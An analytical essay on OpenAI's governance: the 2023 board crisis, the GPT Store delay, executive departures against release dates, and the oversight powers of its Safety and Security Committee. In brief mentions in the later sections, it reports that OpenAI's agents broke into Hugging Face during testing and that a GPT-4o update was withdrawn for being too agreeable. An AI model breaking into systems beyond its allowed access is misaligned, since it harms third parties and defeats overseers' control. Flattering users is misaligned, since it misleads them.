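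David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk about what a nonprofit's board ought to do. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He charged $1,500 an hour, and he was answering questions about assumed facts, including the one that Sutskever could not confirm. When a Microsoft lawyer objected that he knew nothing about AI, Schizer said he could judge a board's responsibilities without that knowledge. That is fair in this case, because checking whether a committee approved something takes persistence and access to its records, but hardly any knowledge of machine learning.

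The verdict in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle any of this. Musk had sued over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins, and the events of November 2023 came up only as evidence. On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed Musk's claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the merits.

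### Why the dismissal failed

The board's lack of information best explains why it dismissed Altman, but does little to explain why he was back within five days, since the directors had already decided that they could not trust him. By then they were unable to enforce the dismissal against opposition from the staff and Microsoft. Altman later made the same point on a podcast, saying that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure of its own kind.

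Murati's reaction makes it hard to blame the board's failure on a lack of power alone. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman and the board had made her interim chief executive, so she was the person at OpenAI most likely to support the dismissal. Yet she testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", and that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". If the board had interviewed witnesses, written down its reasons and secured her agreement beforehand, it might at least have kept her support. Some of the 700 might then have waited to see what happened.

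Sutskever also misjudged the staff. He had not expected them to feel strongly either way, although he had helped found the company and worked there every day. He knew as much about AI as any director anywhere, but that did not help him predict their reaction.

On balance, the directors' lack of practical power best explains the reversal, and their inexperience made it much more likely. Experienced directors would have known that they needed the support of Microsoft and the senior executives, and would have either won it or found out in time that they could not. If they could not, they might have left Altman in place and demanded direct access to the safety committee's records instead. It is hard to believe that four directors, however experienced, could have kept him out against the wishes of nearly the whole staff. The case supports this part of Tallarita's objection most clearly, though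 the directors' reasons for dismissing Altman had more to do with honesty than with profit.

### The GPT Store

The clearest effect on a product was a delay to the GPT Store, a marketplace for "GPTs", versions of ChatGPT that users customise for a particular purpose. On November 6, OpenAI promised in *Introducing GPTs* (2023) to launch the store "later this month". Eleven days later the board dismissed Altman. On November 30, OpenAI emailed people who had been building GPTs to say that the store would open early the next year. The company wrote that it had "expected to release it this month", but "a few unexpected things have been keeping us busy!" The store opened on January 10, 2024, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT Store for custom chatbots and new ChatGPT subscription* (2024) reported.

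News reports differ on which target month OpenAI had missed for launching its GPT store. Bajwa (2023), in *OpenAI delays launch of custom GPT store to early 2024*, gave November. The Verge's *OpenAI’s GPT store delayed to next year* (2023) gave December, and added that this was already later than the date first promised. Bloomberg (2023) reported both months. The November target is certain because OpenAI had published it, but the December one is less so. OpenAI's email of November 30 said "this month", which should mean November, but at least one builder who received it understood it to rule out a December launch. OpenAI may have written the email to be read in December, or moved its target without announcing the change. Before the email arrived, someone in the builders' discussion *Any update about the official launch of GPT store* mentioned having read, though they weren't sure, about a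 launch in the first half of December.

OpenAI therefore probably promised publicly to launch the store in November and later planned privately for December. Counting from the last day of each month, the store was 41 days late against the public promise and 10 days late against the private plan. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches GPT Store, Review System, Management Tools* put the delay at about two months, but that is roughly the whole time from the announcement to the launch.

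How much of the store's delay the crisis can explain depends on the launch date OpenAI was aiming for when it dismissed Altman. Suppose all work on the store stopped from his dismissal on November 17 until his formal return on November 29, then resumed normally, delaying the launch by 12 days. A launch planned for November 30 would move to December 12, leaving 29 days of the delay unexplained. A launch planned for December 31 would move to January 12, two days after the store actually opened on January 10. So if OpenAI had already moved its target to December before the dismissal, the crisis could account for all of the remaining delay. If the target was still November 30, the crisis could account for most of the delay only through after-effects, such as a backlog of other work that pushed the launch past the holidays. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know when the target changed.

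OpenAI did not explicitly blame the crisis for the GPT store's delay. Bloomberg reported that the company was "citing the interruption" caused by Altman's removal and return, but the email mentioned only "unexpected things", and a spokesperson declined to add anything. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays GPT store, but "other great updates" will come sooner* more cautiously wrote that OpenAI was "presumably" referring to the dismissal. The presumption is reasonable, since an upheaval that nearly emptied the company would have taken up staff time. But Bajwa reported another line from the email, about continuing to "make improvements" to GPTs in response to feedback, and when the store opened, PYMNTS gave that as the reason for the delay.

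OpenAI had work to do before it opened the GPT Store. Users had discovered that by asking a GPT for a link, they could download the files its builder had uploaded. OpenAI did not regard this as a security hole, but it added a warning. By January people had made more than 3 million GPTs, and OpenAI had to keep useless and harmful ones out of the listings. In *Introducing the GPT Store*, it announced a new review system that used both human and automated checks. It had also mentioned new review systems in November, so it is unclear how much of this work it did in the extra weeks. To the extent that managers delayed the store to finish the checks, the delay would have happened under a stable board as well.

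OpenAI was also short of capacity. PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Board Replaces Sam Altman as CEO, Saying New Leadership Needed* that three days before the dismissal, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its paid plan, because demand was straining its systems. The leadership crisis therefore could not have caused the pause, which was still in effect in December, according to BGR. Opening a popular new store to existing subscribers would have added to the load.

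The GPT Store's delay also exposed a weakness in management. Builders on OpenAI's forum had asked for news of the launch so that their programmers would not have to work overtime, but the company announced the delay only on the last day of the month it had promised to launch in. One developer told Gizmodo (*OpenAI Chaos Delays GPT Store to 2024*) that they never received the email about the delay and learned of it from a news article. The crisis might excuse a week of silence, but it does not really excuse silence after Altman had agreed to return, when someone could have sent a two-line notice.

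### What kept running

Altman denied that the upheaval had stopped the company's work. In an interview that Gizmodo quoted, he said that staff had kept the products running despite rapid growth, "shipped new features" and continued their research. He did not name the features. According to McKay's *OpenAI Delays Launch of GPT Store to Early 2024*, OpenAI improved its tools for building GPTs that month, adding one-click testing and support for several internet domains. These changes came some time after the tools' launch in early November, so they may not have fallen within the five days.

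If the services did stay up, the executives and engineers deserve most of the credit, because the directors were busy looking for a chief executive. Altman wrote to staff on November 29 that the leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me", though a chief executive thanking colleagues will naturally be generous. Launching a store requires people to agree on rules, payments and a date, whereas keeping an existing product running takes relatively few new decisions, so it makes sense that the crisis would disrupt the store more than ChatGPT.

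Altman also said that OpenAI had not lost "a single customer". Nadella testified that he had tried to reassure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue, which suggests that some were worried. Neither man said how many customers had approached a competitor. Altman's statement would still be true if a business had asked Anthropic or Google for a price that weekend and then stayed with OpenAI. He also said that the company had not lost a single employee, although in the same message he thanked three researchers for having "rejoined".

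## Executive departures and release dates at OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, never returned to work at OpenAI after Altman came back, and he left the company in May 2024. Many other senior managers left over the next two years, mostly without a public crisis. If losing executives slows a company down, the effect should be visible at OpenAI, which has lost many and releases models often.

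OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list dozens of changes to ChatGPT between July 2024 and August 2026, many of them minor, such as an update that made GPT-4o use more emoji. The table therefore includes only the main models and omits smaller or cheaper versions and models made for coding. Two of the included models, o1-preview and o3, belong to a separate series that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering.

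| Model | Release date | Days since the previous model | Senior departures since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | | |
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | 122 | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist (May); John Schulman, co-founder (August) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | 168 | Mira Murati, chief technology officer; Bob McGrew, chief research officer; Barret Zoph, vice president of research (all September 25) |
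| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 48 | |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 113 | |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12, 2025 | 97 | |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 29 | |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 84 | |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 49 | Kevin Weil, head of OpenAI for Science; Bill Peebles, head of Sora; Srinivas Narayanan, technology chief for business applications (all April 17) |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9, 2026 | 77 | Barret Zoph, who had rejoined to run business sales (June); Fidji Simo, head of applications (July 9) |
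| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 56 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety (July); Brad Lightcap, former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer (August) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | 75 | |

Executives may have left even where a cell is empty. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* counts at least 12 senior executives who left in 2025, the year the interval between models fell to 29 days.

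The longest interval, 168 days, did follow the departures of Murati, McGrew and Zoph, but OpenAI released the full version of o1 and a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, during that time. Counting only models with GPT in their names gives a longer interval, 290 days from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, but 135 of those days had passed before Murati announced her departure.

The effect of the April 17, 2026 departures is easier to test because OpenAI was by then releasing models regularly. GPT-5.5 came out six days later and must have been nearly finished when the three executives left. If its interval is counted as before the departures, the average interval from GPT-5 onwards is 65 days before them and 69 days after; if it is counted as after, the averages are 70 and 64 days. The direction of the apparent effect therefore depends on how one release is classified, and because individual intervals range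 from 29 to 97 days, differences this small mean little.

OpenAI may still have slowed down relative to its competitors. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* judged in September 2026 that the company no longer matched the "breakneck pace" of its rivals. That could be true even if the time between OpenAI's own releases had stayed the same, because its rivals might have sped up.

### Murati and the features she held back

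Murati had complained about OpenAI's management long before she left. In a 2022 memo shown to the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit, she wrote that constant panic about projects, people and goals "generates chaos and churn". Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* also quotes her complaint that "in practice our approach is do-everything and do it fast".

Bad management of this kind could delay releases or speed them up. Staff waste work when their projects keep changing, but a company that tries everything at once may still release a great deal. The memo describes OpenAI two years before the first model in the table. If the chaos was there all along, it cannot by itself explain why the company released models faster in some years than in others.

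The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that Murati, as technology chief, had held back search and voice features because she thought they were not ready. Employees complained in the same article of rushed launches and inadequate safety testing, as summarised in Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) similarly found in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled* that she had at times delayed models when safety teams asked for more time, over the commercial teams' objections.

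OpenAI demonstrated its voice feature in May 2024 and planned to begin offering it in late June. In June, the company delayed the release by at least a month because, VentureBeat reported, it needed more time to make sure the feature could "detect and refuse certain content". Only a small group would get it at first. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that all paying subscribers would have it in the fall, with video and screen sharing to follow later. OpenAI released it to Plus and Team subscribers on September 24, early in the fall.

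OpenAI chose to delay the feature, and this looks like competent management because the company had identified a particular fault, announced a new date and kept to it. If Murati made the decision, as the Journal's reporting suggests, she had the authority to do so and direct access to the people testing the product. Neither turmoil nor a staff shortage is needed to explain the delay. But someone who knew only the planned and actual dates, and that the chief technology officer resigned soon afterwards, might well blame instability.

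Murati could not always hold a product back. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o for May 13, 2024, the day before Google's developer conference, and according to a source quoted by Kahn and colleagues, its teams had nine days for safety tests. They asked Murati for more time, but she told them the date could not change. Staff worked days of 20 hours or more. Testing was not quite complete at launch, although the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe. A researcher later found that GPT-4o might be more persuasive than OpenAI's policy allowed. OpenAI blamed that result on a flaw in the test and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determined its release dates.

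Many of the teams that reported to Murati thought o1 was not ready. The same reporters were told that Altman overruled the teams because he wanted to impress investors. Two members of the board's safety committee defended the release, saying that OpenAI had evaluated the model rigorously. But nearly three weeks after the launch, the post-training team, which Zoph had led, was still refining o1's responses, a step that OpenAI normally finishes before a launch.

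Murati announced her departure on September 25 (O'Brien, 2024, *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*). Her spokesperson denied that pressure over releases was a factor. Altman, who had reportedly pushed o1 out, took over direct supervision of the technical staff, including the people who had objected. Some employees told Kahn et al. that they expected less conflict now that colleagues who were reluctant to release anything were leaving.

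If Murati had been the main obstacle, releases should have sped up after she left. *OpenAI brings search features to ChatGPT in challenge to Google* (Ghaffary, 2024) reported the launch of ChatGPT's search feature on October 31, which was 36 days after she announced her departure. That timing fits the idea, but it would also fit if she had held the feature until it was nearly ready. The next main model, GPT-4.5, took longer than o1-preview had, for reasons that began well before she left.

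### Why GPT-5 was late

Microsoft had expected GPT-5 around the middle of 2024, according to *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, OODA Loop's summary of a Wall Street Journal article. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in August 2025, about 13 months later, but the model Microsoft had been waiting for had already come out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. *The $19.6 billion pivot* (Kahn, 2025) reports, citing two former employees, that this model, code-named Orion, was originally going to be GPT-5. Counting from July 1, 2024, Orion was about eight months late.

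Reporters mostly attributed this to technical problems. OpenAI had improved its earlier models largely through pre-training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and had made each model bigger than the last. Orion was meant to continue this approach. Kahn, drawing partly on earlier press reports, describes at least two large training runs, each lasting several months, that fell short of researchers' hopes. Orion handled some language tasks better than GPT-4 but was not much better at coding or mathematics. The supply of human-written text was also running out.

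*Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*, by Palazzolo and Woo, connects OpenAI's trouble developing the model to slower progress across the industry. If they are right, a company that had kept all its executives would have had much the same problem. An abstract of the Journal's article, *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024), says that leadership changes and staff departures "further complicated development". None of these reporters estimated how many weeks the departures added, so any percentage of the delay attributed to them would be a guess.

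Orion was already about 12 weeks late when Murati, McGrew and Zoph announced that they were leaving. GPT-4.5 came out 155 days later, so their departures could have delayed it by at most 155 days. A delay that long would mean that OpenAI would otherwise have released the model on the day of the announcement, which is very unlikely given the failed training runs.

Sutskever's absence could have mattered more because it began in November 2023, while Orion was in development. As chief scientist, he might have persuaded OpenAI to change its methods sooner, but he could not have supplied the missing training text. Kahn quotes him telling a conference in December 2024 that pre-training would "unquestionably end" because "we have but one internet".

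Managers also affected the release date by deciding which projects got computing power. Kahn and colleagues reported that Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote after Zoph's departure that the two of them had clashed fiercely over computing power for the project that became o1. The released GPT-5 combined pre-training with the reasoning methods behind o1 and o3. It was therefore late partly because OpenAI decided to build a different product after the first plan had disappointed. Fortune (2025) reported that subscribers to the $200-a-month plan got GPT-4.5 first and other paying customers had to wait until the following week, because OpenAI did not have enough computing capacity.

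### Simo's departure and GPT-5.6

On July 9, 2026, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's second most senior executive, told staff that she was stepping down because her chronic illness had worsened. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* reported that the company also introduced an agent called ChatGPT Work and merged its coding tool, Codex, into its desktop app. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, had announced beforehand that the launch would be at 10 a.m. Pacific.

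A resignation announced on the day of the launch could hardly have delayed it, since the start time had already been published. OpenAI had also been operating without Simo for some time. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reported her leave on April 3, 97 days earlier.

Those 97 days are a much better test because Simo left due to illness. Executives often leave because a product has failed or because they have lost an argument, and either may explain both the departure and any delay. While Simo was away, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and went ahead with the desktop app. According to Business Chief's *Why is OpenAI Reshuffling its C-suite?*, she had played a key role in that project, which was meant to combine the chatbot, the coding tool and a web browser.

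Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took over product strategy as soon as Simo's leave began, which is probably the main reason the work continued. Simo also ran applications and did not train models, so one would expect her absence to affect the app more than GPT-5.6. The gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 was 77 days, compared with 49 days for the previous gap, but the government had limited early access to GPT-5.6, so it would be unreasonable to attribute the difference to her absence.

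### Departures that followed from the cuts

OpenAI stopped some products around the time senior people left. On April 17, 2026, Weil, Peebles and Narayanan announced their departures. OpenAI was then closing Sora, the video generator Peebles had built, and breaking up OpenAI for Science, the research group Weil had led. A reader might conclude that the projects ended because their leaders left.

The order of events suggests that product decisions led to the departures. Before she went on leave, Simo had urged OpenAI to drop what she called "side quests", and the company discontinued Sora shortly afterwards. The Next Web calls the three departures "inseparable from the strategic decisions that preceded them". It also gives a financial reason for closing Sora, which cost about $1 million a day to run while its users had fallen from around a million to fewer than 500,000. Keeping Peebles would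 probably not have fixed a cost of more than $2 a day for each remaining user.

The explanation fits Peebles and Weil better than it fits Narayanan, who said he wanted to spend time with his family. The cuts also did not stop all work in Weil's group, which released GPT-Rosalind, a drug discovery model, the day before he announced his departure.

If strategy caused both the cuts and the departures, the two would occur together even though neither caused the other. The cuts may also have sped up the main models by freeing staff and computing power, although no public figures show how much of either went to them. The table omits cancelled products, so a video model that OpenAI would have released in late 2026 had it kept Sora is not recorded as late.

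The August 2026 departures were similar in some ways. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that they were strategic, made as OpenAI prepared to go public, and one of its sources called them a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. On that view, the departures were a sign of better management. But the source was anonymous, and a company about to go public has good reason to prefer that description.

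Losing Lightcap and Dresser did not visibly affect GPT-6 Astra, which came out about three weeks later. Lightcap had already given up running large teams, and OpenAI said it did not expect his departure to affect them, according to Channel Insider's *Top OpenAI Executive Brad Lightcap Departs After Nearly Eight Years*. Dresser's departure carried more risk, because she had been filling in for both Lightcap and Simo. Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) reported that OpenAI named her successor at once and that she would stay a few weeks to help with the handover. Both executives worked on the commercial side, so their departures were more likely to disrupt sales than model testing.

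By then Brockman was in charge of nearly all of OpenAI's products. The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* describes him as taking over responsibilities as other executives left. This gave the company continuity but made it depend heavily on one person's time and judgement. In 2024, sources told Kahn and colleagues that Brockman had disrupted Murati's teams by joining projects uninvited and at the last minute, and that OpenAI had pressed him to take a sabbatical. OpenAI said that the sabbatical was his own decision. He may have become a better manager since, or he may have had less opportunity to disrupt other people's projects because he was now in charge of them.

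### What a list of dates misses

Work on a model starts long before its release. Orion had been in development for more than 18 months by December 2024, so OpenAI had made most of the important choices about it before Murati left. Her departure might have had its largest effect on the models released in late 2025, which came out unusually quickly. But by then the company had better reasoning methods and many more employees, having already grown from fewer than 800 people in November 2023 to almost 1,800 in October 2024. A departure could have delayed each model by several weeks without the delay being visible in the release dates. It is also too early to know what effect the departures of August 2026 will have, since the models they might affect could still be in training.

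A company can also meet a release date by doing less work beforehand. The nine days of testing for GPT-4o are the clearest example, and came before most of the departures in the table. Faults have also reached users since then. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and withdrew the update four days later because the model had become too agreeable. In June it withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, after less than a week. In January 2026 it accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 spent thinking at one setting, and restored it 25 days later, on February 4.

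There is little evidence that Zoph's departure contributed to the overly agreeable GPT-4o. His post-training team had shaped how models respond, but he had left seven months earlier, and OpenAI had had time to replace him. None of the reporting links the two, and companies with stable leadership also release faulty software.

GPT-6.2 Astra arrived 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, which looks like a steady pace. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported that it scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Early testers complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops or stopped before finishing a task. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reported that OpenAI believed some of them had missed last-minute improvements. If so, staff were still changing the model shortly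 before launch, which could reflect either careful finishing or a fixed date that left too little time.

A safety specialist would worry most about the departures of Heidecke, the head of safety, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. Both left in July 2026. Even so, OpenAI later slowed GPT-6 Astra to add more testing. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the company might have added the tests whoever was in charge of safety.

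## OpenAI's safety committee and its power to delay models

OpenAI's chief executive normally decides when to release a model, but the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop the release. The committee's chair has testified that it has delayed several models, but hardly anything else about those delays is public.

### The agreement of October 2025

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, which became public in 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object because the nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and holds charitable assets in California. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After both offices intervened,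 OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would control. California investigated the two plans for about a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

The California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI set out the final terms in a memorandum dated October 27, 2025. Delaware obtained much the same commitments in return for not objecting. Special shares give the nonprofit the sole power to appoint the directors of the public benefit corporation (PBC), and it can also remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most work) benefits all of humanity. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) remains part of the nonprofit and has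 an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. It can demand stronger safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

If tests put a model below the "High" level in every category of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI could release it without the safeguards that a High model needs. The SSC could still hold the model back, for example if its members thought the tests were too easy.

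The SSC already had the power to delay models before the restructuring. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in September 2024, and the memorandum describes the approval right as consistent with existing practice. The attorneys general mainly prevented OpenAI from moving the SSC into the for-profit company, where its members would also have owed duties to shareholders.

The rule that directors may consider only the mission favours caution less than one might expect. A director who believes a model will speed up medical research could sincerely conclude that the mission calls for an early release. The same director could argue that OpenAI needs revenue to pursue its mission, which brings back much of the financial pressure the attorneys general wanted to exclude. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, OpenAI also dropped explicit references to safety from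 its mission statement during the restructuring. Delaware's account of the mission still includes the "safe development and distribution" of the technology, so the change may have been less drastic than it sounds.

The extent of the SSC's approval right is unclear. OpenAI has published neither the contract that grants it nor the 2024 document that defines the committee's authority, and Not For Private Gain notes that the company has never explained what counts as a safety or security matter. The SSC's remit covers both the development and deployment of models, but its explicit power to halt mentions only releases. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, when there was no release to halt.

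### What the agreement requires of directors

The memorandum requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent and lets the PBC's board decide whether a particular tie could compromise a director's judgement. Sam Altman is the only employee on the board, so whether the board complies depends on how it judges the other directors' ties. The board must also have committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance, each with only independent members. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that these committees existed.

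The SSC's chair must sit only on the nonprofit's board, and within a year at least one other director had to do the same. The chair may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives whatever information the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they see about safety and security. These rights are generous, but they depend on what managers tell the PBC's directors. Helen Toner had a full seat on OpenAI's board in 2023 and, by her account, Altman still misinformed her about safety checks, so a chair with the same information would have known no more than she did.

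Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, to ensure that they serve the mission and not private interests. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training. This is slightly awkward, because a company employee helps teach directors to put the mission before the company's interests.

None of the 28 clauses requires any director to know about AI, computer security or risk management. The memorandum specifies expertise only for the outside lawyers who help with the training, and that expertise is in governance. It names Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, as the SSC's chair at the time of the restructuring. If he left, OpenAI could replace him with someone who has no experience reading test reports.

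This omission matters most for the SSC's strongest power. When a model has met the company's thresholds, the main reason to stop it is that the thresholds are too lax or the tests missed something. Someone on the committee has to recognise this, or at least know whom to ask. Checking whether managers followed their own procedures takes much less knowledge, as David Schizer argued at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. A committee without experts could still catch a skipped review, but it would rarely have grounds to halt a model that had passed every review.

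The attorneys general may have had good reasons for not requiring expertise. It is difficult to define in a legal document, and few people combine knowledge of frontier AI with independence from the companies that build it. Fan and Nguyen's proposal for a committee of three independent AI safety experts would have addressed the omission, but it would have made seats harder to fill. OpenAI has put at least two people with technical knowledge of AI on the SSC, but it is free to replace them with people who have none.

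### Two formal delays

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit on May 12, 2026. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, its requests for information or data before its final review had ended up delaying the model. He also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

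Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the SSC's power is more than a formality. Rosenbacke and colleagues distrust any power to stop a system if that power has never been used, but the SSC has used at least the milder part of its power. The delays Kolter described were deliberate, and he gave no hint that turmoil or missing staff had caused them. His testimony also counts somewhat against Tallarita's expectation that pressure for profit will override a board's good intentions, because the directors held back products and kept their positions.

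OpenAI has not disclosed which models the SSC delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders cannot tell how much the delays mattered. If both formal requests came after September 2024, when the board set out the committee's authority, they fell within about 20 months. OpenAI released seven main models in that time, from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5, along with many smaller ones. The committee might have delayed two of the company's most important launches or two minor tools.

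The length of the delays matters just as much. The intervals between those main models ranged from 29 to 113 days, so nobody could detect a three-day delay from the release dates alone. A three-week delay would be easier to detect, since it would account for more than 40% of the 49 days between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

Kolter's wording also leaves open whether the SSC ordered the delays or requested them and management agreed. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays they could easily accept. The managers might have chosen to wait anyway, as they did with the voice feature in 2024. A delay that Altman had openly opposed would be much stronger evidence of the SSC's power, but there is no public record of one.

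The SSC's many requests for more data may have taken more time in total than the two formal delays. Some of that time may reflect poor preparation by managers more than caution by the directors. If a committee keeps asking for the same kind of evidence, a competent manager will start to include it in the first report. Without knowing what the SSC asked for, one cannot tell how often the company could have avoided the delay.

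The testimony helped OpenAI answer Musk's accusation that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Kolter was also describing his own committee's work. But he was under oath, and inventing such specific claims would have been risky because the company's records could contradict them.

Some critics doubt that any such arrangement changes what a company does. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She concluded that all three companies ultimately resolve conflicts in favour of their financial interest. The SSC's delays are only a weak counterexample, because delaying a model costs a company much less than giving it up. A product released two weeks late may earn nearly as much as one released on time.

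### Two bankers and an alignment researcher

OpenAI appointed three directors in 2026. It announced David Vélez and Robin Vince on July 21, the same day it disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face break-in. It announced Paul Christiano on September 9. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, published one account of Vélez's and Vince's careers and another of Christiano's.

| | David Vélez | Robin Vince | Paul Christiano |
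|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Founded and runs the digital bank Nubank; former venture investor | Runs the bank BNY; former chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs | Alignment research; testing frontier models for the US government |
| Ties to OpenAI | Nubank is a prominent customer | BNY is a prominent customer | Led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 |
| Nonprofit's board | Votes | Votes | Votes |
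| PBC's board | Votes | Votes | Observes without a vote |
| SSC | No role announced | No role announced | Member |

The announcement of the two bankers' appointments mentions no work on AI safety. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said their experience would be invaluable as OpenAI served more businesses and people. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, took the appointments as a sign that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in 2027. That is a good reason to recruit people who know finance. Vince may be more useful for safety than his job title suggests, because a bank's chief risk officer has to check the work of colleagues who want to complete deals. But he would still need someone else to tell him whether a test of a model was sound.

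Christiano could make that judgement himself. He contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This is one of the basic methods of alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked on evaluating frontier models at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

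When Christiano joined, he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He called his appointment neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the public to judge the company by results that outsiders can verify. He used to work at OpenAI but left five years before his appointment. He remains a government adviser, but in that role he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The government therefore loses his help with testing models, which is the expertise he brings to the SSC.

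Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that Christiano would join both boards, but he is only an observer on the PBC's board. The safety expert therefore votes on one board, while the two new directors without a background in AI safety vote on both. Observer status protects his independence, since he owes no duty to the PBC's shareholders, but he also cannot vote on the PBC's budget, executive pay or choice of chief executive, all of which affect how much safety work the company does.

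Only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors, Kolter and Christiano, do not also sit on the PBC's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. This overlap weakens the nonprofit's power to remove the PBC's directors. If a removal needs a simple majority and everyone votes, Kolter and Christiano would have to persuade at least four of the other nine, who would be voting on a fellow PBC director or on themselves. Halting a model through the SSC is more realistic because it doesn't require removing a director.

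### The complaint about staff and commercial ties

The main critics of the SSC are campaigners. Not For Private Gain's assessment comes from five people at two advocacy organisations, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, who consider the restructuring a major loss for the public. *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher, arguing that it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit. Neither is neutral, but most of their factual claims come from public records, and Not For Private Gain also credit OpenAI where they think it has complied.

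Not For Private Gain's central complaint is that the SSC consists only of part-time directors and seems to have no staff of its own. The nonprofit has hired people to give away money, but there is no public evidence that it has hired anyone to help oversee the PBC. The nonprofit still had no chief executive in September 2026. At the trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, and said that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization".

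Not For Private Gain treats this answer as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten what the nonprofit is for. That may be a little harsh, since he was answering a question about research, and it would make little sense for the nonprofit to build a second laboratory. But the SSC's members do need help reading the test results from someone who does not work for the managers presenting them.

A shortage of staff could make the SSC too lenient or too slow. A director with a full-time job elsewhere might skim a long technical report and approve the model, or might ask for more data and delay the launch. A few full-time analysts could follow the tests as they happened and raise questions weeks earlier. Better resources might reduce the delays that Kolter described, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to provide them.

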